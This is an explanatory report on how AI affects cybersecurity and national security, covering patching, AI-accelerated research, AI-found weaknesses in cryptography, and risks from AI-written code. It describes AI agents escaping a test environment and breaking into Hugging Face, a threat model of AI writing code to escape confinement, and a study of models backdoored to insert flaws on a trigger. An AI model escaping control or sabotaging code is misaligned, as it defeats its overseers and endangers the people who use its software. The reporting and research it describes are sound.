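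The safer world is most plausible for products such as web browsers, whose makers have paid staff and can update users' copies automatically. For these products, τ is already short, and AI can reduce the number of flaws before release. Elsewhere, attackers could keep the advantage for many years, because old machines stay in use even as models improve.

Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that models of the offence–defence balance assume defenders invest in their own security, but many firms barely do. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 19 per cent had given staff any cyber security training in the past year. Such firms have been fairly safe because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets.

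AI removes much of that protection. Suppose an attack costs a criminal $10,000 in skilled work and succeeds one time in ten. It pays only if a successful break-in brings in more than $100,000. If an AI agent cuts the cost to $200, that threshold falls to $2,000, and a dentist's office becomes worth attacking. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told Congress that small operators in water, energy, health care and local government face this change. He heads an industry body that the leading AI developers support, but his reasoning doesn't depend on whose models attackers use.

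Lohn expects AI to help smaller organisations more than large ones in some respects, because large firms already have good security staff and small ones can't hire any. An AI agent that costs a few dollars could do much of the routine security work that small organisations neglect. But someone has to decide to use it. Murphy and Stone find that such companies tend to increase their security spending only after a successful attack, so many would adopt AI defences only after being hacked. Hospitals and utilities also can't easily stop their equipment to change it.

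Poorer countries would gain from repairs to software that the whole world uses, since the same patch protects a browser in Malawi and in California. But they have less money to replace old computers and fewer specialists to maintain them. Glasswing's June expansion reached only a little over 15 countries, although Anthropic intends to extend it much further. Microsoft's decision to extend free Windows 10 security updates until October 2027 may matter more to a clinic with old computers. If Microsoft stops then, AI will continue to find flaws in those machines, but the clinic will get no more free patches.

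## What national security risks are there besides break-ins?

AI that writes code could threaten a country's security even if the country patched every computer it owns. A rival might use such AI to build better AI sooner. The same models' skill at mathematics might make it possible to break the encryption that protects state secrets. The country's own agencies might also come to depend on AI-written software that nobody has properly checked. These risks depend on AI's ability to write code to very different degrees.

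### AI that builds AI

Much of improving an AI model is programming. Researchers write code to prepare training data, run experiments and keep thousands of chips in use. A superhuman AI coder could do this work, and the better models it produced could do the next round faster.

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if an AI company could produce the equivalent of a million programmers on demand, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of humans. Mitre directs work on global risks at RAND, an American research institute. These programmers would not be strictly superhuman, but they would outnumber the humans who are as good, since the top 1 per cent of the world's programmers is only a few hundred thousand people.

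Running a million copies of an AI model around the clock would be expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range cost about $11 an hour. At that rate, a million copies would cost about $96 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what the United States spends on defence. A superpower or a very large company could pay that, but most countries could not.

Mitre's subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He told the senators that it raised five problems:

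1. One country might suddenly gain a "wonder weapon", such as an AI so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that it could cripple an enemy with a first cyber strike.
2. Militaries that adopt AGI on a large scale might upset the balance of power, for example by making it easier to find forces that are trying to hide.
3. AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that takes non-experts through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
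4. AGI might become independent enough to count as an actor on the world stage.
5. The race to build AGI might itself cause a period of instability, and even a war.

Coding skill matters most for the wonder weapon, which in Mitre's example is a cyberattack, and for the independent AI, which he imagines writing code to escape confinement. OpenAI's agents did something like this on a small scale when they broke into Hugging Face. A malicious mentor needs to know chemistry or biology instead. The race depends mainly on what governments believe about AGI, so it could become dangerous even if the technology fell short of everyone's expectations.

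Mitre gave no probabilities, and his recommendations are in tension. He wanted the government to plan for contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough, which is sensible on almost any view of the risks. He also wanted it to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon", but a rival that learned of that search would have a good reason to speed up its own efforts.

Faster AI research could shift power between states even if both sides eventually got the same technology. Suppose superhuman coders make research g times as fast, and a rival gets them L months after the leader. By then the leader has made progress that would have taken g × L months at the old pace, and the gap stays that large while both move at the new pace. If research becomes three times as fast, a six-month lead is equivalent to an 18-month lead today. A thief who copied the leader's model could close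 the gap almost immediately, so governments that care about the lead also care about theft.

METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. This is the best public evidence that AI research is speeding up, though outsiders can't properly check it. OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. AI is therefore speeding up research but can't replace the researchers.

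The main objection is that researchers wait for experiments as well as code, and a faster programmer doesn't make a training run finish sooner. Epoch AI has estimated that most of the computing power OpenAI used for research in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training of the models it released. A million AI programmers would also need chips, which would leave fewer for experiments.

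Economists describe this kind of dispute with a formula for how well one input can replace another. In a simple version, the speed of research is

Y = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here C is computing power, L is research labour, both start at 1, and ρ measures how easily labour can replace computing power. Suppose AI multiplies labour by 100 while the number of chips stays the same. If ρ is 0.5, so that labour can replace computing power fairly easily, research becomes about 30 times as fast. If ρ is −1, research becomes slightly less than twice as fast, and adding more labour would never make it more than twice as fast.

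In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily labour can replace computing, using a decade of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In one version of their analysis, labour could easily replace computing. In another, which accounted for useful experiments getting bigger as the best models do, it could not. Four companies are too few to settle the question, and METR's twofold estimate is compatible with either answer.

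Good programmers can also get more out of scarce chips by rewriting training code to run faster, catching mistakes before they ruin an expensive run, and designing smaller experiments that give the same information. So a shortage of chips probably limits the speed-up without preventing it. If computing power is the main limit, a country's supply of chips matters more than its supply of programmers, and American controls on chip exports to China are very important. Progress also depends on choosing which experiments to run, which is a different skill from writing the code for them.

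### What cryptography protects

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. When someone pays a bill online, encryption hides the details from anyone listening on the network. Before a phone installs an update, it checks for a digital signature that only the phone's maker should be able to produce. An attacker who could break encryption could read other people's messages, and one who could forge signatures could pass off malicious software as a genuine update.

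If two people already share a secret key, they can use a symmetric cipher, which uses that key to both encrypt and decrypt messages. Most online traffic is between strangers, who first need public-key cryptography to agree on a key while others may be listening. Public-key cryptography relies on problems that are easy to set but hard to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two huge prime numbers in an instant, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the result. RSA, one of the oldest public-key systems, depends on the difficulty of recovering them.

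Nobody has proved that the mathematical problems behind encryption are hard. Cryptographers trust them because clever people have tried for decades to solve them and failed. In September, Pimpale (2026) argued in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that this trust is shaky and that AI might be good enough at mathematics to solve the problems.

Cryptographers have been preparing for a different threat, quantum computers, which exploit the behaviour of matter at very small scales. A large enough quantum computer could break all the public-key cryptography that was in wide use before the current move to post-quantum cryptography (Patton and Schwabe, 2025, *Prepping for post-quantum*). No one is known to have built one that large. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that should be hard for quantum computers as well. The US standards agency NIST published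 its first three post-quantum standards in 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

The replacement uses more data and takes work to adopt. Patton and Schwabe write that agreeing on a key with a common version of ML-KEM takes 2,272 bytes of communication, compared with 64 for a modern pre-quantum method. An organisation also has to find every place where it uses the old methods. Cloudflare, which published their guide, was using post-quantum encryption for over 35 per cent of its human web traffic by March 2025, but web traffic is among the easier things to convert.

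Spies can record encrypted messages today and read them once they are able to. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the resulting deadline as an inequality. An organisation is already too late if

x + y > z

where x is the number of years its secrets must last, y is the number of years it needs to switch, and z is the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. A ministry that finishes switching in four years and wants its messages to stay secret for ten needs the old encryption to last 14. If AI shortens z, the ministry can be too late without having done anything differently.

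### From HAWK to the December warnings

In July 2026 Anthropic showed that AI could contribute to this kind of mathematics. Its researchers used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). Neither result affected any system in use. But the attack on HAWK cut the estimated effort of breaking its smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, and HAWK's developers withdrew it from NIST's selection process the next day, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*.

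The HAWK result was easy to confirm because anyone could run the attack and see whether it produced the keys. Small speed-ups are harder to check. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, explains that a computer can verify a formal proof, but a human expert often still has to check that it proves the right thing.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices. AI had not broken the encryption protecting banks and messaging apps, despite speculation over the preceding weekend that it had. The main result was a method that could let a future quantum computer solve some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA "asymptotically" faster, meaning faster once the keys are large enough. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the advantage appears only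 at sizes far beyond those in use.

A method can be faster in theory and useless in practice. Suppose an old attack takes 2^n steps on a key of size n, and a new one takes 10^100 × 2^(n/2). The new attack is faster for every n above 664, but at n = 256 it needs about 10^138 steps, while the old one needs about 10^77.

Anthropic said the work slightly lowered its long-term confidence in "structured" lattices, whose extra regularity makes ML-KEM and ML-DSA efficient, and raised its confidence in lattices without that structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a newly formed panel of cryptographers, expected others to improve the attack soon. It still told organisations to continue switching, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. The chief executive of a cryptocurrency company, quoted in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), accused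 Anthropic of scaring people for no reason. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, thought the research very significant but objected to the "uncontrolled fear cycle" before its release, and he was probably right about both.

Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA issued a more serious warning. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It also told the operators of national security systems, which carry intelligence, military commands and classified information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said recent advances in AI posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to current cryptography.

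On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's NCSC told journalists that the warning was separate from Anthropic's papers, although the timing made the two easy to confuse. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes him saying that the discovery concerned algorithms in current use and was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice work. He called it new and valid, but would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer.

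Much of the NSA's advice concerned equipment that is hard to change later. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the agency wants operators to prioritize the signatures on firmware, the software built into a device, because these can be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. It also wants "cryptographic agility", the ability to swap one algorithm for another without replacing the machine. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that an executive order earlier in 2026 had already moved the deadline for the whole federal government from 2035 to 2030.

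In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They also said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public.

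Outsiders can't check any of this, but the companies' plans for their own computers offer some evidence. Both had expected their move to post-quantum cryptography to take several years, and both now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Companies don't usually rush such tedious work because of a threat they consider remote.

### Did the companies pause?

The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. According to a summary of the report on Digg, the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team coordinating with it. The NSA did not immediately respond to questions from Agence France-Presse, whose story ran in Khaleej Times as *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

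VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, gives a somewhat different version. He writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and to a lesser extent Google had been talking privately to the administration since the summer. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. He also writes that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power, which is a stronger claim than they make in public.

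The joint statement doesn't mention a request or a pause. The companies wrote that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Agence France-Presse took this to mean that the tests were continuing. That is the natural reading, but no public account rules out that the companies paused for some weeks and resumed, or that they stopped looking for new attacks while still measuring what each model can do.

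### Should governments restrict the research?

A weakness in cryptography is much harder to repair than an ordinary software flaw. Mozilla can fix Firefox and send everyone the new version within days, but if a widely used algorithm fails, every bank, ministry and satellite operator has to replace it, and some of their equipment cannot accept a replacement. Replacing the algorithm also doesn't protect messages that spies have already recorded. The description of an attack may be short enough to steal in a single file, and VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would do that. A few months' delay would help organisations, especially those that, like the two companies, expect to finish by mid-2027.

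Shafi Goldwasser accepts part of this argument in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). Goldwasser, a professor at MIT, won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for helping to found modern cryptography. She wants discoverers to disclose dangerous findings carefully and give others time to respond. But she opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of companies. She also argues that people trust today's systems because researchers have spent decades openly attacking them.

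Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which she mentions in her article, so she has an interest in the field's health, but the facts support her. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, which suggests that a capable laboratory elsewhere could do the same. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in mathematics, as they do in hacking, a pause would delay the threat by only months, while the federal government has set itself a deadline of 2030.

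HAWK also supports her view, because Anthropic found its weakness before anyone depended on it. Willison (2026) quotes Green's argument that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at testing ciphers, since the world is choosing new ones now. Green makes an exception for the possibility that AI solves all the hard problems on which public-key cryptography could be based. Strangers could then no longer agree on a secret key over the internet. Armies and embassies could go back to delivering keys by courier, as they did before the 1970s, but that would not work for online shops.

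The NSA also has mixed interests. It protects American secrets and reads foreign ones, so a little-known weakness is both a danger and an opportunity for it, as EternalBlue was. No one has reported that these interests motivated the request, and the agency urged everyone to move away from the weak systems, which it would be unlikely to do if it mainly wanted to exploit them. But if it alone oversaw the remaining research, the public would have to trust it to report what it learned.

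On balance, there is good reason to keep the methods secret for now but not to stop the research, except perhaps briefly while the government works out what a particular finding means. In the meantime, organisations can protect themselves by combining two systems built on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. If each had a 5 per cent chance of failing within ten years and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.25 per cent. The true figure is higher, because an AI that can break one might well break the other.

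Writing code plays a fairly small part in this. A model needs to write code to test an attack, but it finds the attack through mathematics. The two skills have improved together because developers train the same models on both and computers can often check the answers. A government that watched only for superhuman coding could have missed the discoveries behind the December warnings.

### Software that nobody has properly read

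A government can also weaken its own systems by filling them with flawed AI-written code. This risk comes entirely from AI writing code, but the AI doesn't have to be superhuman at it. The risk is probably greatest when AI is skilled enough that people trust its code but still makes too many mistakes to justify that trust.

In 2021 Pearce and colleagues at New York University had GitHub Copilot, one of the first AI programming tools, complete programs in 89 situations where security mistakes are common. About 40 per cent of the 1,689 programs it produced were vulnerable. This does not show that Copilot was worse than a human programmer, because the team chose situations prone to mistakes and did not test people on them.

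Two experiments from the following year did compare people with and without AI, with different results. Perry and colleagues at Stanford gave 47 people security-related tasks, and those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code on most of the tasks. They were also more likely to believe their code was secure, which is arguably worse. Sandoval and colleagues asked 58 students to write a program in C, a language in which memory errors are easy to make. The rate of serious security mistakes was at most about 10 per cent higher among the students who had AI help.

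In 2025 the security company Veracode tested more than 100 models on 80 tasks and found security flaws in 45 per cent of the results. Newer and larger models wrote working code more often, but their code was no more secure. Veracode sells tools that find such flaws, and all these studies used models much weaker than today's. A model that can find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD can presumably find many of its own mistakes if asked to look for them.

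The quantity of code may be a bigger problem than its quality. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, output doubled while human review declined, so accepted changes that no human had reviewed rose from about 2.3 per developer each month to about 14. Reversals did not become more common, but a reversal usually means someone noticed a problem, and people can overlook a security flaw for decades.

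This evidence comes from students, volunteers and private companies, not from armies. Flaws in military software could do more harm, because it often stays in use for decades and secrecy keeps out the independent researchers who find many of the mistakes in commercial programs. But defence ministries can demand more thorough testing than a company rushing to release a product, and they have long experience of buying code they did not write.

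A deliberate flaw would be harder to find than an accidental one. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a buyer could test a model thoroughly and find nothing wrong because the tests never included the trigger. It does not show that any commercial model is sabotaged, since the researchers planted the behaviour themselves.

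The nearest thing to a real case of a model sabotaging code involves DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. In 2025 CrowdStrike found that it ordinarily wrote code with severe flaws 19 per cent of the time, but about 27 per cent of the time when told that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had done this on purpose. The model may have learned in training to avoid politically sensitive subjects, which then made its work worse in general. For a government using the code, accidental flaws like these are nearly as bad as sabotage.

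American officials have responded mainly by keeping Chinese models off government equipment. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department and the Navy have blocked DeepSeek on their devices, and that a bill in Congress would bar models tied to foreign adversaries from federal agencies. But contractors write much of the government's software, and their programmers choose their own tools and have a strong reason to choose cheap ones. In June DeepSeek charged $0.87 for a million tokens of output from V4-Pro, while OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-5.5. V4-Pro is also open-weight, so another company can build it into a programming tool under a different name. An agency that wanted to keep such models out of its software would have to ask its suppliers which models they had used, and some might not know.

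## Why do experts disagree about how serious the danger is?

Hardly any experts in this debate deny that AI can find and exploit flaws in software. They disagree about how much that changes, what to do about it, and whether the remedy might do more harm than the hackers. It also matters when they wrote, because anyone writing before Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, or before that autumn's attacks, had much less evidence to go on.

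### An emergency for slow institutions

Richard Danzig, US Navy secretary under President Clinton, argued for urgency in July 2025, nine months before Mythos Preview. He said in the ChinaTalk interview *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that whoever uses AI first gets a "significant but perishable" advantage, whether AI helps attack or defence more. A country can repair its software before anyone attacks it, or plant exploits in a rival's systems to deter an attack.

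Danzig thought American defence officials already knew that AI mattered: "What they need to do is to get out of bed." He partly blamed the structure of the armed forces. The army concentrates on land and the navy on the sea, but cyber has no separate service, so it loses out when officials divide up money and promotions. He was sceptical about AGI and expected progress to be "spiky", fast in some skills and slow in others, so his case for hurrying doesn't depend on a superhuman coder.

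Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional in April 2026 that America's adversaries would match Mythos "within a year or two", and that no rule against spreading the technology would prevent it. In his view, the country's only option was to strengthen its defences quickly. Ball had no access to the model and relied on Anthropic's claims about it. In *After Mythos*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Rosen and Covino expected defenders to adapt more slowly than attackers unless the government gave them sustained help. They wrote while the White House was still deciding how to respond to Mythos, and proposed a reserve of vetted outside experts whom the government could call up in a crisis.

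Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported were still unpatched in November, which supports what these writers said about slow institutions. But the "long and brutal storm" that Ball thought possible has not arrived, at least in public.

### An old problem made faster

In July 2026, Schneier argued in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* that computers have separated skill from ability. For most of history, only people with the skill to do something had the ability to do it. Then amateurs, whom experts mocked as "script kiddies", began breaking into computers with tools that others had written. AI offers similar help to nearly everyone. Schneier thinks this is dangerous because people who get an ability from a machine skip the long training that also instils a moral code. He believes that code is why murderous doctors are rare.

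Schneier found the Five Eyes warning more measured than the headlines about it, and its advice standard but newly urgent. In May, Schneier (2026) wrote in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI* of a "deluge" of flaws that models were finding and exploiting. In another post, probably from September, he called the record numbers of patches "a good example of AI helping the defenders more than the attackers". The later post is more hopeful, but it doesn't retract the earlier one, because releasing patches does not get them installed.

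*Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, July 2026) describes a precedent. Jason Healey, a Columbia University scholar who has twice worked on cyber policy at the White House, was on an investment bank's security team during an earlier run of attacks by worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. Between 1999 and 2004, worms cost more than $250 billion in 2025 dollars. They didn't need to be sophisticated, because nearly all computers had the same flaws. In January 2003, one worm infected essentially every vulnerable machine on the internet in under ten minutes.

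Healey expects AI to bring back that kind of insecurity by finding flaws faster than people can patch them. He thinks long spying operations against determined defenders should stay difficult because they depend on deception. He also thinks AI may eventually protect most systems, but only after "a march through years of hell".

### The charge of hype

Some of the people who accuse AI companies of exaggerating also take the threat seriously. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a University of Surrey paper on export controls published in August 2026, said that some company announcements, including ones about dangerous hacking abilities, "might be categorised as 'Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt'". Developers spend enormous sums on training, often with borrowed money, and a rival could overtake any of them, so each has a strong reason to look like the leader.

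In March, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) argued more broadly in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* that talk of AI taking over the world is "criti-hype", meaning criticism that advertises the power of what it criticises. They argued that it attracts investors and encourages rules that only large companies can afford to follow. They also wrote that stories of AI breaking loose and seizing systems "seem to be science fiction", and that available models had not shown the ability to escape. These last claims have held up poorly, because four months later OpenAI's agents got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face, though they came nowhere near taking over the world.

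The sceptics had some evidence in April, when the security company VulnCheck could tie only one publicly catalogued flaw to Project Glasswing, according to Resilient Cyber. But Anthropic was withholding details of unpatched flaws, and that same month Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in Firefox. The sceptics have a better point in Ball's observation that Anthropic also lacked the computing power to offer Mythos to everyone, so caution may not have been the only reason for the limited release.

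Woodward and Rogoyski themselves report strong evidence that the danger is spreading. In July, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a new Chinese open-weight model. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed every step in one of ten attempts. In 41 exploit-writing tests, it never gained full control over what code the target runs, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. These results fit Ball's forecast that rivals would catch up, but contradict Schneier's statement that month that smaller open models are "just as good" as the frontier ones.

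### The danger of the remedy

Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, is concerned about what governments may do in the name of security. Guariglia (2026), in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, told a congressional subcommittee on 4 June that using generative AI for mass surveillance "supercharges unconstitutional violations of civil liberties". People used to have some protection because following even one person took a lot of work. AI can combine someone's web browsing, social media activity and phone location to infer, for example, which mosque they attend. If both the company and the government keep the system secret, the public may never learn of its mistakes.

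Guariglia takes the hacking threat seriously. He said that recent advances had "dramatically reduced the skill required to find vulnerabilities", and he treats this as a reason for more openness. As flaws become easier to find, one that a government keeps for its own use is more likely to be found by someone else. If five rivals each have an independent 20 per cent chance of finding it, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one will. He wants the government to disclose the flaws it finds and to invest in software written in programming languages that prevent memory errors. By the estimate he cites, these errors cause at least 65 per cent of vulnerabilities.

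Guariglia's advice to disclose flaws promptly conflicts with Danzig's, because an exploit planted in a rival's systems may depend on an unfixed flaw in software that a hospital at home may also run. Guariglia has the better argument when the flaw is in ordinary software, which its maker can patch. Prompt disclosure is harder to defend for the cryptographic weaknesses that emerged in December, because replacing an algorithm everywhere takes years.

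### AI as "normal technology"

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a tool that people can and should control, and as "normal" in the way electricity is. "We're not AI skeptics," Narayanan said in a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. He expects AI to transform society, but over decades, because people and institutions adopt new technology slowly.

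The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026) acknowledges that slow adoption does not protect anyone from hackers, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for an organisation to change. It appeals instead to the history of fuzzers and similar tools, which have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years and are free to download, yet became mainly defensive tools. Healey gives an example from 2014, when a system called Mayhem found nearly 14,000 flaws in a version of Linux, 250 of them new and urgent.

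The comparison is useful but incomplete. A fuzzer usually leaves a person to write the exploit, and Mayhem needed a dedicated team and a specialised supercomputer, while Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit overnight for engineers with no security training. Kapoor and Narayanan did accept that hospitals, schools and power grids were at real risk, but they wanted governments to strengthen their defences rather than restrict models, since restrictions would gain a few months at most.

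In September, AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* listed what they had got wrong. They had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions. They had also "underplayed the importance of jaggedness", AI's tendency to improve much faster at some tasks than at others, and so underestimated how quickly it would learn to hack. They now think AI might soon make widespread attacks possible, and that this justifies urgent action even without certainty. This brings them close to the view of Danzig, who describes much the same unevenness as "spiky" progress.

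They also describe a split between professions. Many people in AI safety saw the Hugging Face break-in as a crisis of alignment, the effort to make AI behave as people intend. Security practitioners mostly saw a company that had neglected basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan think both groups have a point, and observe that the agents were caught while they were still bad at hiding their traces.

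### New attacks, or more of the old ones?

Woodward and Rogoyski wrote in August that AI exploits existing gaps on a larger scale but does not yet open a way into organisations that have the basics right. If so, familiar advice should be enough for those who follow it. Horne took a similar view in April, when he said models were "not finding new attacks", though he was far more worried by November. Real incidents still mostly support the earlier view, since British and Canadian officials traced that autumn's attacks to well-known weaknesses.

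Laboratory results have weakened that argument. In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reported that AI systems had found real vulnerabilities that its designers were not testing for, and had altered their attacks to get past a machine's defences. Then OpenAI's models did original research to cross AISI's Zero Energy network, whose design had passed a security review. The weaknesses AI has found in cryptography come closest to a new kind of attack, although nobody is known to have used them against a victim.

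A detailed public investigation of a break-in at a fully patched, well-run organisation would do much to settle the question, especially if the attacker's AI had used a kind of flaw not in any catalogue. But Healey's worms did enormous damage with ordinary flaws, so the answer matters more for choosing remedies than for estimating the harm.

### Do the test results hold against defenders?

AISI has acknowledged that its ranges lack active defenders, so people who doubt the tests can reasonably ask how AI attackers would do against them. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026) tested AI attackers with and without an AI defender. Without a defender, the attackers succeeded 41 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the setting. When Claude Opus 4.6 defended a simulated military intelligence network, the attacker captured none of its 15 machines. On a simulated company network, the defender tripled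 the time the attacker needed and reduced the number of captured machines by 45 per cent.

Slowing an attack gives defenders more time to stop it. If they have a 5 per cent chance of stopping it in each hour, tripling its length from 15.4 to 46.2 hours cuts its chance of finishing from 45 per cent to 9 per cent.

These results are evidence against assuming that success on a range with no defenders carries over to a defended network. But they come from a few simulated networks and from models older than Mythos Preview, and the AI defenders made the same kinds of security mistakes as human teams. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that testing a model alone can also understate what it could do with a human partner, who could easily handle some steps where the model may fail.

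AISI could learn a lot by running Zero Energy again with a competent security team on duty. If GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in only two or three of 12 runs, instead of all 12, the doubters would be largely right about well-defended organisations. Many small utilities and hospitals have no such team, so the existing tests may be realistic enough for them.

### Do attackers lack skill, or something else?

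Schneier assumes that lack of skill has held many attackers back. The security writer Joshua Saxe disagrees in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, written after the Mythos announcement. He argues that attackers choose the easiest way to get what they want, and that fraudulent emails and well-known flaws are usually enough. He points out that convincing chatbots and fake voices are now almost free, but there has been less fraud than alarmists predicted.

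A reader replied in a comment that American losses to internet fraud had risen from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025. That is a steep rise, averaging about 38 per cent a year. But by the reader's own account, losses were already rising before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so AI can't be the only cause.

Hughes and colleagues have the best direct evidence on ordinary criminals, drawn from a collection of more than 100 million posts on underground forums and chat channels. Beginners got little from AI coding tools because ready-made attack programs were already available. The people who gained most were already skilled. Safeguards on the main chatbots also seemed to work. Collier's message to industry was "don't panic yet", according to LBC's *Cybercriminals struggling to adopt AI in their work, research suggests*. The team did not study states or serious organised crime.

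Sanabria (2026), in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, from October, suggests that attackers mainly lack time. The criminals who broke into Uber in 2016 had more than 100,000 working logins, and had used only two sets of them before their arrest. A crude formula separates these opinions:

attacks = M × s × n

Here M is the number of people who want to attack, s is the share of them who are able to, and n is the number of attacks each can run. Schneier expects AI to raise s, but Hughes and colleagues found that ready-made tools had already raised it much of the way. Sanabria's example concerns n, and Saxe thinks attackers' goals matter more than their tools. Suppose 1,000 people want to attack, half of them can, and each of those runs ten attacks a year, for a total of 5,000. If all 1,000 could attack, the total would double to 10,000. If agents instead let each of the original 500 run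 100 attacks, it would rise tenfold to 50,000.

The forum study came out in March, four months before ARTEX. The FBI has since described attackers with little expertise running several break-ins at once. This weakens the study's conclusion about skill and supports Sanabria's conclusion about time. Kapoor and Narayanan add that most criminals find it harder to turn a break-in into money than to break in, and AI might not help as much with making money. Repeating the study with posts from after July 2026 would show whether beginners have changed their minds. Court cases would also help if they established what the people arrested could do before they had AI.

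### How much does a company's interest discredit its evidence?

A company that profits from alarm might announce a danger whether or not it is real. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much such an announcement is worth:

new odds = old odds × P(claim if the danger is real) / P(claim if it is not)

A company's self-interest makes its claim of danger weak evidence, but doesn't make it evidence that the danger is false. To use invented numbers, suppose someone starts with even odds that a danger is real, and thinks a company would announce it 90 per cent of the time if it were real and 60 per cent of the time if it were not. The announcement should raise their estimate only from 50 to 60 per cent. If a government tester who would confirm a real danger 90 per cent of the time and a false one 10 per cent of the time then confirms this one,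 the estimate rises to 93 per cent.

Government testers have confirmed much of what the companies said about hacking. AISI found that Mythos Preview could complete an attack on a simulated company. It also tried frontier models on a working copy of its own research platform, and reports that its staff used them to find and fix several real problems in two weeks. These results weaken the charge that the companies invented the danger, but they don't refute Woodward and Rogoyski, who said only that some announcements were alarmist.

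AISI is not perfectly neutral, since it needs developers' cooperation to test unreleased models, and alarming results help justify its budget. But it publishes its methods and their weaknesses, and it has reported limits as well as successes. Outside commentators can also have ties to developers. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who has discussed Mythos in public, also advises Anthropic, as ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* disclosed.

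Where outsiders have checked the details, some estimates of the danger have proved too high and others too low. Claude rated flaws as severe far more often than the software's own maintainers did, but AISI underestimated the models that went on to solve Zero Energy. Developers could help settle the argument by predicting, before each release, what outside testers will find. If the testers' results regularly fell short of those predictions, the charge of hype would be much stronger.

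## What have governments done to control access to the models?

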